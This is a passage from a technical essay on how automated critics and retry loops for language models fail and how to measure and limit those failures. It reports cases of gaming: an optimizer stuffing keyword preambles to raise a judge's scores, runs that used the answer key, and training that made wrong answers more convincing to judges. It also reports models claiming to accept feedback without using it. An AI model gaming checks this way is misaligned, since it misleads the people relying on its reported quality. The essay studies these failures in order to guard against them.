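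Loops from 2026 show similar gaps between the critic's score and an independent one. In *VeriPhy* (2026), a critic checks whether generated videos obey the laws of physics, and the loop tries to repair the clips the critic flags. By the critic's measure, 63 of 87 flagged clips improved and only 8 of 502 others got worse. Scores from an independent rating model did not change. That model may have been too coarse to detect real improvements, but no measure outside the loop confirms any.

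*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a loop that writes exam questions and optimizes them against a single judge. A second judge, from another vendor and with a different rubric, agreed only weakly with the first judge's accept-or-reject verdicts (kappa 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly every item gets the same verdict, so the two judges may have agreed on most questions. Still, a pass rate from such a loop measures only how often its own judge accepts the questions.

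Revisers can also learn to raise a critic's scores without improving the work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a meaningless boilerplate preamble full of them, and the scores rose. External checks also failed when the answers were accessible. Runs that obtained the answer key scored 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

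Training against a critic produces the most extreme case. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics against a model's own verdicts, in a setup that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel that required judges from three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. A retry loop probably puts less pressure on its critic than training does. Zhou notes that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a reviser that is right 95% of the time can inflate its pass rate above its accuracy by at most five points.

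### Errors that the critic cannot detect

A critic can limit which errors a loop corrects even if the reviser never learns to exploit the critic. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, divide wrong outputs into those the critic detects and those it accepts. The loop works only on the errors the critic detects.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the critic misses a quarter of them, so it detects 300 errors and accepts 100. If every round corrects half of the remaining detectable errors, the total falls toward 100 but never below it. The lowest error rate the loop can reach is the initial error rate times the miss rate, here 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

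Rajput and colleagues built the model for a system that retrains a cheap language model on the answers a stronger one rejects. Retraining on detected mistakes may also stop the language model from making some of the undetected ones. In a simulation, this spillover lowered the error floor from the predicted 33% to 25%, while the critic measured an error rate of about 5%. They could not observe the floor in real language models, because retraining made their small models worse.

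A critique-and-retry loop usually stops revising an output once the critic accepts it, so later rounds can't fix an error the critic missed. Revision can also turn an error the critic would catch into one it misses. Suppose, for simplicity, that the critic never flags a correct output, and that in each round 40% of the flagged outputs become correct, 10% end up with errors the critic misses, and 50% still have errors it catches.

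| Round | Errors the critic reports | True errors if revision hides none | True errors if revision hides 10% of flagged outputs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 150 | 250 | 280 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 | 220 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 137.5 | 190 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 118.8 | 175 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 109.4 | 167.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 100 | 160 |

The critic's reports are the same for both loops, so they can't be used to tell which loop is running. By round five the critic misses more than 90% of the remaining errors, up from 25% at the start, although the critic has not changed.

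Critics can miss a large share of errors. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check Qwen2.5 models' solutions to school mathematics problems. It missed 12% of the smallest model's errors and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's, presumably because a better model's mistakes are more convincing. Upgrading the reviser can therefore make an unchanged critic less effective.

A stronger critic catches more errors, but it can also reject correct answers. On harder mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers the critic missed from 42% to 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. These false alarms do more damage the more accurate the reviser already is.

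Adding critics helps if they miss different errors. In the simulation, four critics with independent blind regions lowered the floor from 25% to 14%. Zhou's panel of three model families suggests that the blind regions of real models overlap a good deal.

### Giving the critic the evidence

Sometimes a critic misses an error because it wasn't given the evidence needed to detect it. For example, a summary can read well but contradict a source the critic doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested repair loops whose judges lacked the material the output had to be consistent with. On two of three collections of tasks, the results were worse after the loop than before it, and on the third the change was within noise. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing material. It therefore makes sense to check what material the critic is given before paying for a better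 one.

Claude Code's /goal command has this limitation because its evaluator reads only the conversation. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an evaluator that runs as a separate process and uses its own tools to read the database, version history and web analytics, so it can check an agent's claim that the metrics improved.

### Models that check their own answers repeatedly

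Self-checking seems to get worse over the rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, eight open models judged their own reasoning, and the answers they accepted left the loop. Over the rounds, the models flagged a growing share of the remaining wrong answers but accepted a rapidly shrinking share of the remaining right ones. The overall share of correct verdicts didn't show this decline, since it stayed between 70% and 87% in every round.

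These loops still corrected more answers than they made wrong. The models corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and changed 3.9% of those that were right to wrong ones. By the break-even formula, rates like these raise accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 73%.

Selection may explain part of the decline. Suppose a model has 100 right answers, of which 80 are conventional and 20 unusual, and it accepts 95% of the conventional ones and 20% of the unusual ones. In the first round it accepts 80 answers, leaving 4 conventional and 16 unusual ones. If these stay right and just as unusual after revision, the model accepts only 7 of the 20 in the second round. Its acceptance rate for right answers has dropped from 80% to 35% without any change in its judgment. The published figures cover only answers still in the loop, so they cannot be used to separate this effect from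 a real decline.

Hiding the answer from the model during part of the check helps a little. In the same study, models responded to factual and arithmetic questions about an answer without seeing it, then judged the answer against their responses. They caught 59% of wrong answers instead of 55%, without raising more false alarms.

### When a different model is the better critic

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine datasets. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The researchers rated critics by "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. This is roughly how much accuracy a loop gains if it discards each rejected answer and tries afresh until the critic accepts one.

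Verifier gain can favor a critic that makes more mistakes. Take a reviser that is right 60% of the time and two critics, one lenient and one strict:

| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 78% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 91% |
| Average attempts per accepted answer | 1.5 | 2.2 |

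The strict critic gives fewer correct verdicts but a better final result, because wrongly rejecting an answer only leads to another attempt. If the loop revises the rejected answer instead of starting over, a false alarm can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the strict critic's advantage may disappear.

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, larger gains when they checked another model in the same family, and the largest when they checked a model from a different family. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were similar to those of the model they were checking. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves. This may be partly because such models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a further self-check to catch. Phrases like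 "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. All of these results concern a single verdict on each answer, so repeated rounds with comments could behave differently.

Evidence that judges favor outputs from their own model family is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found such a preference, but notes that a judge may prefer those outputs because they are better. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this kind among leading models. *CSWBench* (2026) found signs that a GPT judge favored GPT models in one of two settings, but not by enough to change the ranking of the twelve models it compared.

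A critic that doesn't favor the reviser's prose may still share its misconceptions. Choosing a critic from a different family doesn't guarantee a good one either. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 come from different families, but GPT-4o-mini still missed 55% of the larger model's errors. A sensible first choice is a critic from another family that is at least as capable as the reviser at the task, but only measuring its miss rate can confirm that it is a good critic.

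### When the supplied tests run out

External checks avoid many of these problems, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to test. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents a finished program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild the program. The agents could run the original on any input, and hidden tests determined their score.

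One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, worked for 20 hours on delta, a program that displays the differences between versions of a file. After six hours, its output matched the reference program's exactly on all 34 supplied examples. It then began inventing test cases, and later wrote a generator that produced 500 random ones in eight mock programming languages. In the last six hours, 79% of its edit-and-test cycles went into fixing generated cases, up from 0.3% in the first six.

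The agent kept fixing cases, but the number of hidden tests it passed rose only from 706 of 949 after 10.5 hours to 714 after 20. Each cycle gained an average of 0.69 hidden tests in the first six hours and 0.006 in the last six. Many of the remaining failures involved submodules, navigation or blame (which shows who last changed each line). Among the agent's last 590 cycles, Lyu and colleagues could identify only five that tested any of these features.

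Once the examples matched, the reference program could still have given the agent the right output for any input, including one that used submodules. Lyu and colleagues write that the agent had no external signal at that point, but that is true only of the examples. The agent had a reliable check but kept applying it to the wrong cases. A separate run with several agents passed 143 of the 235 tests that this agent failed at the end. In that run, the main agent kept assigning new work by feature, which spread the checking over the whole program.

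Most single agents instead stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs by hand, and every one ended just after the agent's own check had passed. In one task, agents merged normal output and error messages into one stream before comparing the two programs. This hid the fact that the new program sent its messages to the wrong stream, and dozens of hidden tests failed as a result.

A prompt can make an agent check more widely. Adding one sentence that instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to try every command and option of the reference program before writing any code raised its average score on 16 hard tasks by 6.7 points. Letting the agent delegate to parallel copies of itself raised the score by 8.8 points but cost far more. The added sentence did not help the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping.

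Old tests can also miss new faults. On another task, an agent added a rule that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which made ordinary multi-line programs fail. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, so none revealed the fault.

### Testing the critic

A designer can test a critic on outputs that a person or an external check has already judged. The wrong outputs should be mistakes the current reviser really made, since errors planted by hand are often easier to spot. The right ones should include unusual solutions, because the critic is more likely to flag those by mistake. A dozen examples are too few, because even with 100 wrong outputs, of which the critic misses 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 13% to 29%.

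The next step is to insert these outputs into the loop, unmarked, at the first round and at several later ones, with the same kind of history that real outputs would have. This assumes that the models treat them like any other outputs, which may not be true of a model that recognizes tests. If the critic's false alarms or misses on this fixed set increase from round to round, the history is probably affecting its judgment, and clearing the history may help.

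The fixed set cannot show whether the mix of real outputs has changed. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the critic would perform identically on a fixed set in every round while missing a growing share of the errors that remained. Checking the critic therefore also requires labeling a random sample of real outputs from each round, including those the critic accepted, and recomputing the rates.

These rates turn the critic's reports into an estimate of the true error rate. Let s be the share of all outputs that the critic flags, m its miss rate, f its false-alarm rate and q the true share of wrong outputs. Then s = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f, which gives

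q = (s − f)/(1 − m − f).

If the critic flags 30% of outputs in round one, with a miss rate m of 40% and a false-alarm rate f of 5%, the true error rate is about 45%. By round five it flags only 8%, which would imply an error rate of 5.5% if m and f were unchanged. If the miss rate has risen to 80%, however, the true error rate is 20%. As m + f approaches 1, the critic's verdicts carry almost no information and this method of estimating the error rate becomes useless.

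At least one judge should stay outside the loop. Its verdicts must not be shown to the reviser or used to decide when to stop or which prompt to keep. The best choice is a person or an external check, applied to a random sample of accepted outputs, because those contain the undetected errors. If about 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 is enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly four percentage points. Where people are too expensive, a fresh copy of the critic without the loop's history is better than nothing. It did well in the essay experiment, but a model from another family is preferable because the copy shares the critic's blind spots.

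The outside judge loses its value if designers keep adjusting it against the same examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed 51.9% of the time. Designers should therefore keep some of the labels out of all tuning. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages cited by AI search tools, recommends not telling the judge which version is the revised one, showing it the versions in random order, and keeping one measure that involves no judge, such as whether a user clicked on the result.

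## Setting when and how much to revise

Even a well-tested critic raises some false alarms, so a loop needs a rule for which verdicts to act on and how much to change. Factory engineers face the same decision when a machine makes a part slightly the wrong size and they must choose whether to adjust the controls.

### Deming's funnel

W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality management, used a marble and a funnel to show the harm of too much adjustment. Someone drops the marble through the funnel at a target, marks where it lands, and may move the funnel before the next drop. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, compares four rules for moving the funnel. Leaving it in place gives the best results. Moving it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, scatters the landing spots more widely. Measuring that move from the target instead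 sends the marble farther and farther out on alternate sides. Placing the funnel over the last landing spot makes it wander off at random, much like a reviser that works from the latest draft without checking the original brief.

Deming credited the demonstration to Lloyd Nelson and called this kind of adjustment "tampering". The Deming Institute gives the example of changing an organization's policy to suit the latest employee survey. Olsen teaches the lesson with a toy dart gun. When the first dart lands to the right of the line, some students always tell the shooter to aim left.

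The cost of adjusting is easy to calculate. Write x for the funnel's distance from the target and w for the marble's random scatter, which averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared scatter). The marble lands at x + w, and the person moves the funnel by −k(x + w), where k is the gain. The funnel's new position is

x − k(x + w) = (1 − k)x − kw.

The scatter of one drop has nothing to do with where the funnel stood, so the two variances add. Once the variance of the funnel's position settles at some value V, it must satisfy

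V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k).

Each landing adds fresh scatter to the funnel's position, so the variance of the misses is

V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − k).

With no adjustment this is σ². At k = 0.5 it is a third larger, at k = 1 it doubles, and at k = 1.5 it is four times as large. It grows without limit as k approaches 2, the gain at which the word-count loop stopped converging.

In *Lec 20*, a lecture from an MIT manufacturing course, Hardt (2008) recounts from memory a study of a mineral-processing plant where the operators were always changing the settings. With management's agreement, a researcher disconnected the operators' controls without telling them, and the variance of the output fell.

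Constant adjustment is not always a mistake, however. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the funnel's conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. One condition that matters is drift. Suppose the funnel's mount also slips between drops, by a random amount with variance σ². The variance of the misses then grows without limit if nobody adjusts the funnel, but settles at about 2.7σ² with k = 0.5.

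Only the reviser changes a finished document between rounds, so Deming's warning against tampering with a stable process applies to it more directly than to a chemical plant. A pull request is a mixed case, because other people keep changing the code it has to fit.

### Random misses in a critic's verdicts

In a critique loop, the funnel's position corresponds to the document's true error, and the marble's landing spot corresponds to the error the critic reports. The scatter is the random part of the verdict, which a designer can measure by having the critic score the same document several times. The essay judge that lowered a details score from 9 to 7 on an unchanged essay showed a lot of scatter.

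The document's own error then has variance V = kσ²/(2 − k). A document that is already on target stays there if nobody revises it. If the reviser corrects the full reported error every round (k = 1), V equals σ², the variance of the critic's noise.

A lower gain adds less of the critic's noise to the draft but corrects real errors more slowly. Suppose a document is 100 words short and the critic's count is typically off by 20 words in either direction. With a gain of k = 1, the root-mean-square error drops to 20 words after one round and stays there. With k = 0.5, it is 51 words after one round, 27 after two and 17 after three, and it settles near 12. It therefore makes sense to allow large changes to a poor first draft and only small ones later.

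### When most of the outputs are already right

Many critics give a verdict rather than a number, and their random errors appear as false alarms. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are right, and the critic flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 45 wrong outputs and 95 right ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. If revision repairs 40% of the flagged wrong outputs and breaks 20% of the flagged right ones, the loop fixes 18 outputs and breaks 19.

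The same critic and reviser give very different results on batches that start out better or worse:

| Right at first | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 180 | 80 | 72 | 16 | +56 |
| 950 | 45 | 95 | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| 990 | 9 | 99 | 3.6 | 19.8 | −16.2 |

In the middle row, using the critic is still better than revising all 1,000 outputs, which would fix 20 and break 190 at the same rates. But a flagged output there has only a 32% chance of being wrong. By the earlier break-even condition, revising flagged outputs at these rates fixes more than it breaks only if that chance is above one third.

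The rule for combining critics can matter more than the quality of each critic. A loop that runs until every critic approves, like the Codex loop at OpenAI, revises after a single objection. With three independent critics of this quality, at least one objects to 27% of the right outputs. In the batch with 950 right, the loop then fixes 20 outputs and breaks 51. A loop with two independent critics that revises only when both object fixes 16 and breaks 2. Real critics share many of their mistakes, so both effects would be weaker in practice. Still, a designer who adds critics for safety should check how many objections trigger a revision.

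### Answers that change too much or too little

How readily a model changes its answer also depends on the form of the answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (November 2025), gave six small and mid-size models the same questions in two forms, one where the model wrote its answer freely and one where it picked from a list of options. One set of questions asked whom a pronoun refers to, and the other targeted common misconceptions. The models then reviewed their previous answers for up to five rounds without outside help.

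Rahmani and colleagues report that free-form answers changed often. Early changes were mostly useful, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as the text drifted from the question. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, which preserved right choices but also tended to preserve wrong ones. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B started with a wrong option, switched to another wrong one, kept it for several rounds, and chose the right one only in round five.

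The published accuracies support only part of this account. Averaged over the six models and three ways of prompting them, they are:

| Questions | Form | First answer | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Free | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Pronouns | Multiple choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Misconceptions | Free | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| Misconceptions | Multiple choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

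Scores on free answers about pronouns rose by a point early and then stayed flat. On misconceptions they fell by two points in the first round, so even the early changes did more harm than good there. The clearest gain came on multiple choice, where answers are supposedly harder to change. Judging by the percentages, the sets have only about 120 and 95 questions, so a handful of answers can move a single model's score by several points. Qwen2.5-3B's fall from 81% to 68% on free answers about misconceptions, with the plainest prompt, is large enough to take seriously. On the multiple-choice form of those questions, the same model rose from 61% to 64%.

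Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, classified whole sequences of answers rather than single changes. They call a sequence redundant if the answer is right throughout, so that extra rounds only cost money, drifting if the answer moves between right and wrong, and stubborn if it is wrong throughout, even if the wrong answer changes. The mix depends heavily on the model. On school mathematics, 94.3% of GPT-4's sequences were stable, while 89% of those from the smallest Llama 2 model were unstable.

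These models date from 2023, but the round-by-round figures for GPT-3.5 show its answers drifting at first and then resisting change. The first three percentage columns are shares of all answers, and the last two are the corruption and correction rates calculated from them.

| Round | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after | γ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 5.1% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 23.5% |
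| 2 | 4.5% | 4.9% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 20.3% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 11.3% |

Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. By the fourth round, the model was changing a third as many right answers to wrong ones as in the first, but it was also correcting only half as many wrong answers. A designer who looked only at how few answers were still changing might conclude that the loop had finished its work, even though more than a fifth of the answers were wrong and rarely changed.

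### A range of errors to leave alone

A deadband is a range of small measured errors that a loop deliberately ignores. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins about machine tools. Each adjustment of such a machine has a fixed cost, while the cost of running off target grows with the square of the deviation. Box and Jenkins showed that the cheapest policy is to do nothing until the forecast deviation crosses a limit on either side of the target, and then to correct the full deviation.

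A deadband is useful when adjustments have a fixed cost or when they are inaccurate. Del Castillo and Göb cite a later result that a similar policy is best even if adjusting costs nothing, provided the adjustments are inaccurate. The second reason fits a language model better, since a call can be cheap but a revision can always introduce a new fault.

For a single decision about whether to revise, let ê be the best estimate of the error and P the variance of the error around that estimate. Without a revision, the expected squared error is ê² + P. If the reviser tries to remove ê but misses by a random amount with variance s², it is P + s². Revising therefore helps only if |ê| > s. For example, a reviser that typically misses a requested length by 15 words should not revise a draft estimated to be less than 15 words short. If the objective also adds a penalty C for revising and weights squared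 error by a, the condition becomes ê² > s² + C/a.

The estimate should draw on several scores, not just the latest. Box and Jenkins's rule uses a forecast that blends new measurements with old ones. For an unchanged document, a plain average of several scores serves the same purpose. Suppose the loop instead revises whenever a single score falls more than two standard deviations from the target. If the noise is normally distributed, a perfect draft then has about a 5% chance of triggering a revision in each round and about a 37% chance of triggering at least one in ten rounds.

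Documents usually have more than one quality that matters. Del Castillo and Göb extend the policy to two measurements, replacing the band around the target with a region. Their region is a tilted square, which means the policy allows a correction once the sum of the two deviations, each in units of its own variability, passes a limit. They chose this shape because it makes the mathematics manageable, and they suspect that a circle would be slightly better. With either shape, being somewhat unclear and somewhat inaccurate can together justify revising a draft when neither fault would alone.

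A deadband needs a scale for measuring faults, but the distance between "hard to follow" and "clear" has no natural unit. A critic's severity labels are opinions too, so a deadband that ignores faults labelled "minor" works only as well as the critic can tell minor faults from serious ones.

### Evidence before a change

Another safeguard is to require the critic to support its objection before the reviser may act on it. The verify-first prompt described earlier is a weak form of this. A stronger form requires evidence that another program or person can check, such as an input on which the code fails or a sentence in the source that contradicts the summary.

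In *TEaR*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model translate a passage, list the errors in its translation by type and severity, and revise only if it judged that a correction was needed. Acting on GPT-3.5's reports of omissions lowered an automatic quality score by 0.7 or 1.2 points, depending on the prompt, while acting on omissions reported by GPT-4 with human help raised it by 4.3 points. Acting on reports of mistranslation helped in every case, though far more when the reports came from GPT-4 and a human. The reports covered different sentences, so the comparisons are not like for like, but they suggest deciding separately for each type of error how much evidence to require before revising. Feng and colleagues also infer that weaker critics tend to overstate the number of errors.

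However, evidence helps only if it can reveal the error. Liu and colleagues also tested CRITIC, a loop that runs the model's code and shows it the output. In the first round, GPT-3.5 changed 7.3% of all answers from right to wrong, no better than without running the code. Later rounds mostly did less damage, but accuracy still ended a point below where it started. Code based on a misreading of the problem can still run and print a number, so seeing the output may not reveal the mistake.

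A loop can also check each revision against the answer it would replace. In Liu and colleagues' Instruct-of-Reflection, a separate "instructor" model compares the two and, if they differ, picks the better one. With this check, no round turned more than 1.8% of GPT-3.5's answers from right to wrong, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78.3% to 84.6%. Accepting every revision instead lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across the models and datasets.

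Part of that gain comes from a short hint about how to approach each problem, which the instructor also receives. GPT-3.5 scored 84.0% when given a hint before a single attempt, which took two model calls, while the full method needed about seven on average. Across all the mathematics tests, the full method still led the hinted attempt by 2.4 points, so choosing between versions probably helps too.

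### Small edits and fresh starts

Editing only the passage where a fault was found puts fewer good passages at risk. If a document has 50 correct claims and rewriting each one carries an independent 1% chance of corrupting it, rewriting the whole document introduces at least one new error about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Rewriting only two of those claims does so about 2% of the time.

There is little direct evidence for small edits. Feng and colleagues compared their method, which gives specific feedback, with a prompt that called every earlier translation "bad". Specific feedback scored 0.7 points higher on the same kind of quality measure. This suggests that telling the reviser what is wrong helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edit size. Some faults also can't be fixed in one place. If a fix changes what a function returns, every piece of code that calls the function has to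 change too, and a reviser confined to the flagged line would leave the program broken in a new way.

At the other extreme, the loop can discard the draft and start again. This is like dropping another marble through a funnel that nobody has moved, because the new draft does not carry over the old one's errors. The task is still just as hard, though. If first drafts contain three wrong claims on average and the current draft has three, a new one will probably be no better, while an edit that fixes two of them leaves one. Regeneration helps when the current draft is clearly worse than a typical new one, which is a good reason to reserve it for severe errors.

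A wrong short answer contains little worth saving, so Instruct-of-Reflection prompts for a new solution when the answer has not changed and the instructor marks it wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model kept answering that teaching at a New York state university requires a doctorate, and gave the right answer only after starting over. The average benefit seems small, since a version that only chose between old and new answers, without regenerating or stopping early, scored within about half a point of the full method. That version needed all four rounds, while the full method averaged 2.2.

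### The cost of caution

All of these safeguards let some real errors through. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 outputs are right. Suppose the critic can produce reproducible evidence of an error in 60% of the wrong outputs it flags and, mistakenly, in 5% of the right ones it flags. Suppose also that limiting edits lowers the repair rate from 40% to 30% and the breakage rate from 20% to 5%.

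| Rule | Fixed | Broken | Right afterwards | Original errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0 | 0 | 950 | 50 |
| Revise every flagged output | 18 | 19 | 949 | 32 |
| Require evidence | 10.8 | 1.0 | 959.9 | 39.2 |
| Limit the edit | 13.5 | 4.8 | 958.8 | 36.5 |
| Require evidence and limit the edit | 8.1 | 0.2 | 957.9 | 41.9 |

Either safeguard alone makes a useless loop helpful, but using both is worse than using either one. The evidence rule removes nearly all the false alarms, so keeping edits small prevents little further damage and mainly makes repairs less likely.

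When many first drafts are wrong, requiring evidence before revising can leave fewer outputs right than revising every flagged output. If only 600 of the 1,000 outputs are right at first and the other rates stay the same, revising every flagged output raises the total to 732, while requiring evidence raises it to only 686. The best setting depends on how many first drafts are right as well as on the repair and breakage rates, so a team that upgrades its model should recalculate it.

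## Keeping failed attempts from piling up

A critique-and-retry loop needs a rule for what the reviser sees after the critic rejects an output. Self-Refine passes on every earlier draft and comment, while Reflexion keeps one to three short lessons. A record of failures can help the reviser avoid a mistake, but it can also do harm. Controllers that keep a running total of past errors have a similar problem.

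### A heater at its limit

Suppose a room loses one degree every ten minutes, and its heater can add at most two degrees in that time. If the controller sets the heater to add half a degree every ten minutes for each degree the room is below its 20 °C target, the room settles at 18 °C, where the heater only replaces the lost heat.

To close that gap, engineers add integral action, a second term based on the sum of all errors so far, including the current one. As long as the room is too cold, the sum grows and the controller requests more heat. In each ten-minute step it requests 0.5e + 0.1S degrees of heat, where e is the current error and S is the sum.

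The room starts at 10 °C, and for the first few steps the controller requests six or seven degrees while the heater delivers two. The heater is saturated, meaning a larger request produces no more heat. The last two columns show a controller that stops adding to S while the request is above the heater's limit.

| Step | Temperature (°C) | S | Heat requested | Heat delivered | Temperature with clamping (°C) | S with clamping |
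|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 45 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 55 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 7.9 |
| 14 | 24.0 | 45 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19.8 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Without clamping, the room reaches 20 °C at step 10, but by then S is 55. Holding the room at 20 °C requires an S of only 10, since 0.1 × 10 replaces the one degree lost per step. Only negative errors can reduce S, so the room has to spend time above 20 °C to remove the surplus of 45. The heater stays on full through step 14, and the temperature peaks at 25.5 °C. The overshoot over all later steps adds up to the same 45.

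Engineers call this build-up of stored error "windup". With clamping, the room warms slightly more slowly near the end but overshoots by less than a hundredth of a degree.

The same problem occurs in buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, simulates a controller that keeps running while the heating is off for eight hours overnight. The sum keeps growing during that time, and after the restart the room temperature overshoots its target by more than 6 °C.

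### Ways to limit the stored error

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois call the method in the table conditional integration or clamping. Other engineers use "clamping" to mean a cap on the sum. In this example, a cap of 20 on S would cut the overshoot from 5.5 degrees to about 1.5, but the sum could still reach twice the value the room needs.

Back-calculation keeps adding errors to the sum but also reduces it in proportion to the gap between the requested and delivered corrections. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) applies the method to an underwater vehicle and calls this gap the "control deficiency". If the controller subtracts 2.5 from the sum for every degree of heat requested but not delivered, the room overshoots by about 0.3 degrees.

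A reset sets the accumulated error back to zero. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends switching off the controller whenever the heating is off, so that no error accumulates. In the paper's simulation, this method and back-calculation each kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

Resetting the sum S at the wrong time loses useful information, because the sum also stores how much heat the room needs. If S is reset while the room is steady at 20 °C, the controller sets the heat to zero in the next step, and the temperature falls to about 18.5 °C before the sum builds up again.

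### When more feedback stops changing the answer

A language model has no maximum output like a heater's, but it can reach a point where further criticism doesn't improve its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this point by making the criticism as good as they could. When a solver model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. It was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. The loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so no round could turn a right answer wrong.

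The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then much more slowly. The target was the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback it got, so it already accounts for poor feedback. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below target on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

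To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining errors of the two Claude versions. On the four datasets they report, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to "feedback resistance", where the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not use it successfully. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

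The share was 100% for both versions on AIME 2024, but that set has only 30 problems, so there were few failures to classify. It was also 100% on GPQA for Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning. "Resistance" also includes cases where the solver tries to follow the feedback but can't. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. It seems at least as likely that they couldn't follow the feedback as that they ignored it.

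Some of the other failures do look like stubbornness. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a solver that crossed off each rejected option would need at most four attempts, but the models often went back to the same one or two. When asked whether they understood the feedback, they answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they usually said they would update their beliefs. A designer therefore can't rely on a reviser's assurance that it has understood and accepted a comment.

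Solvers also improved least on questions where they were most certain. Jiang and colleagues measured certainty by sampling fifty answers and checking how much they varied, but the prompt for these samples already contained the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer fifty times despite the feedback will probably give it again in the next round, so this result mostly describes the resistance to feedback and does little to explain it.

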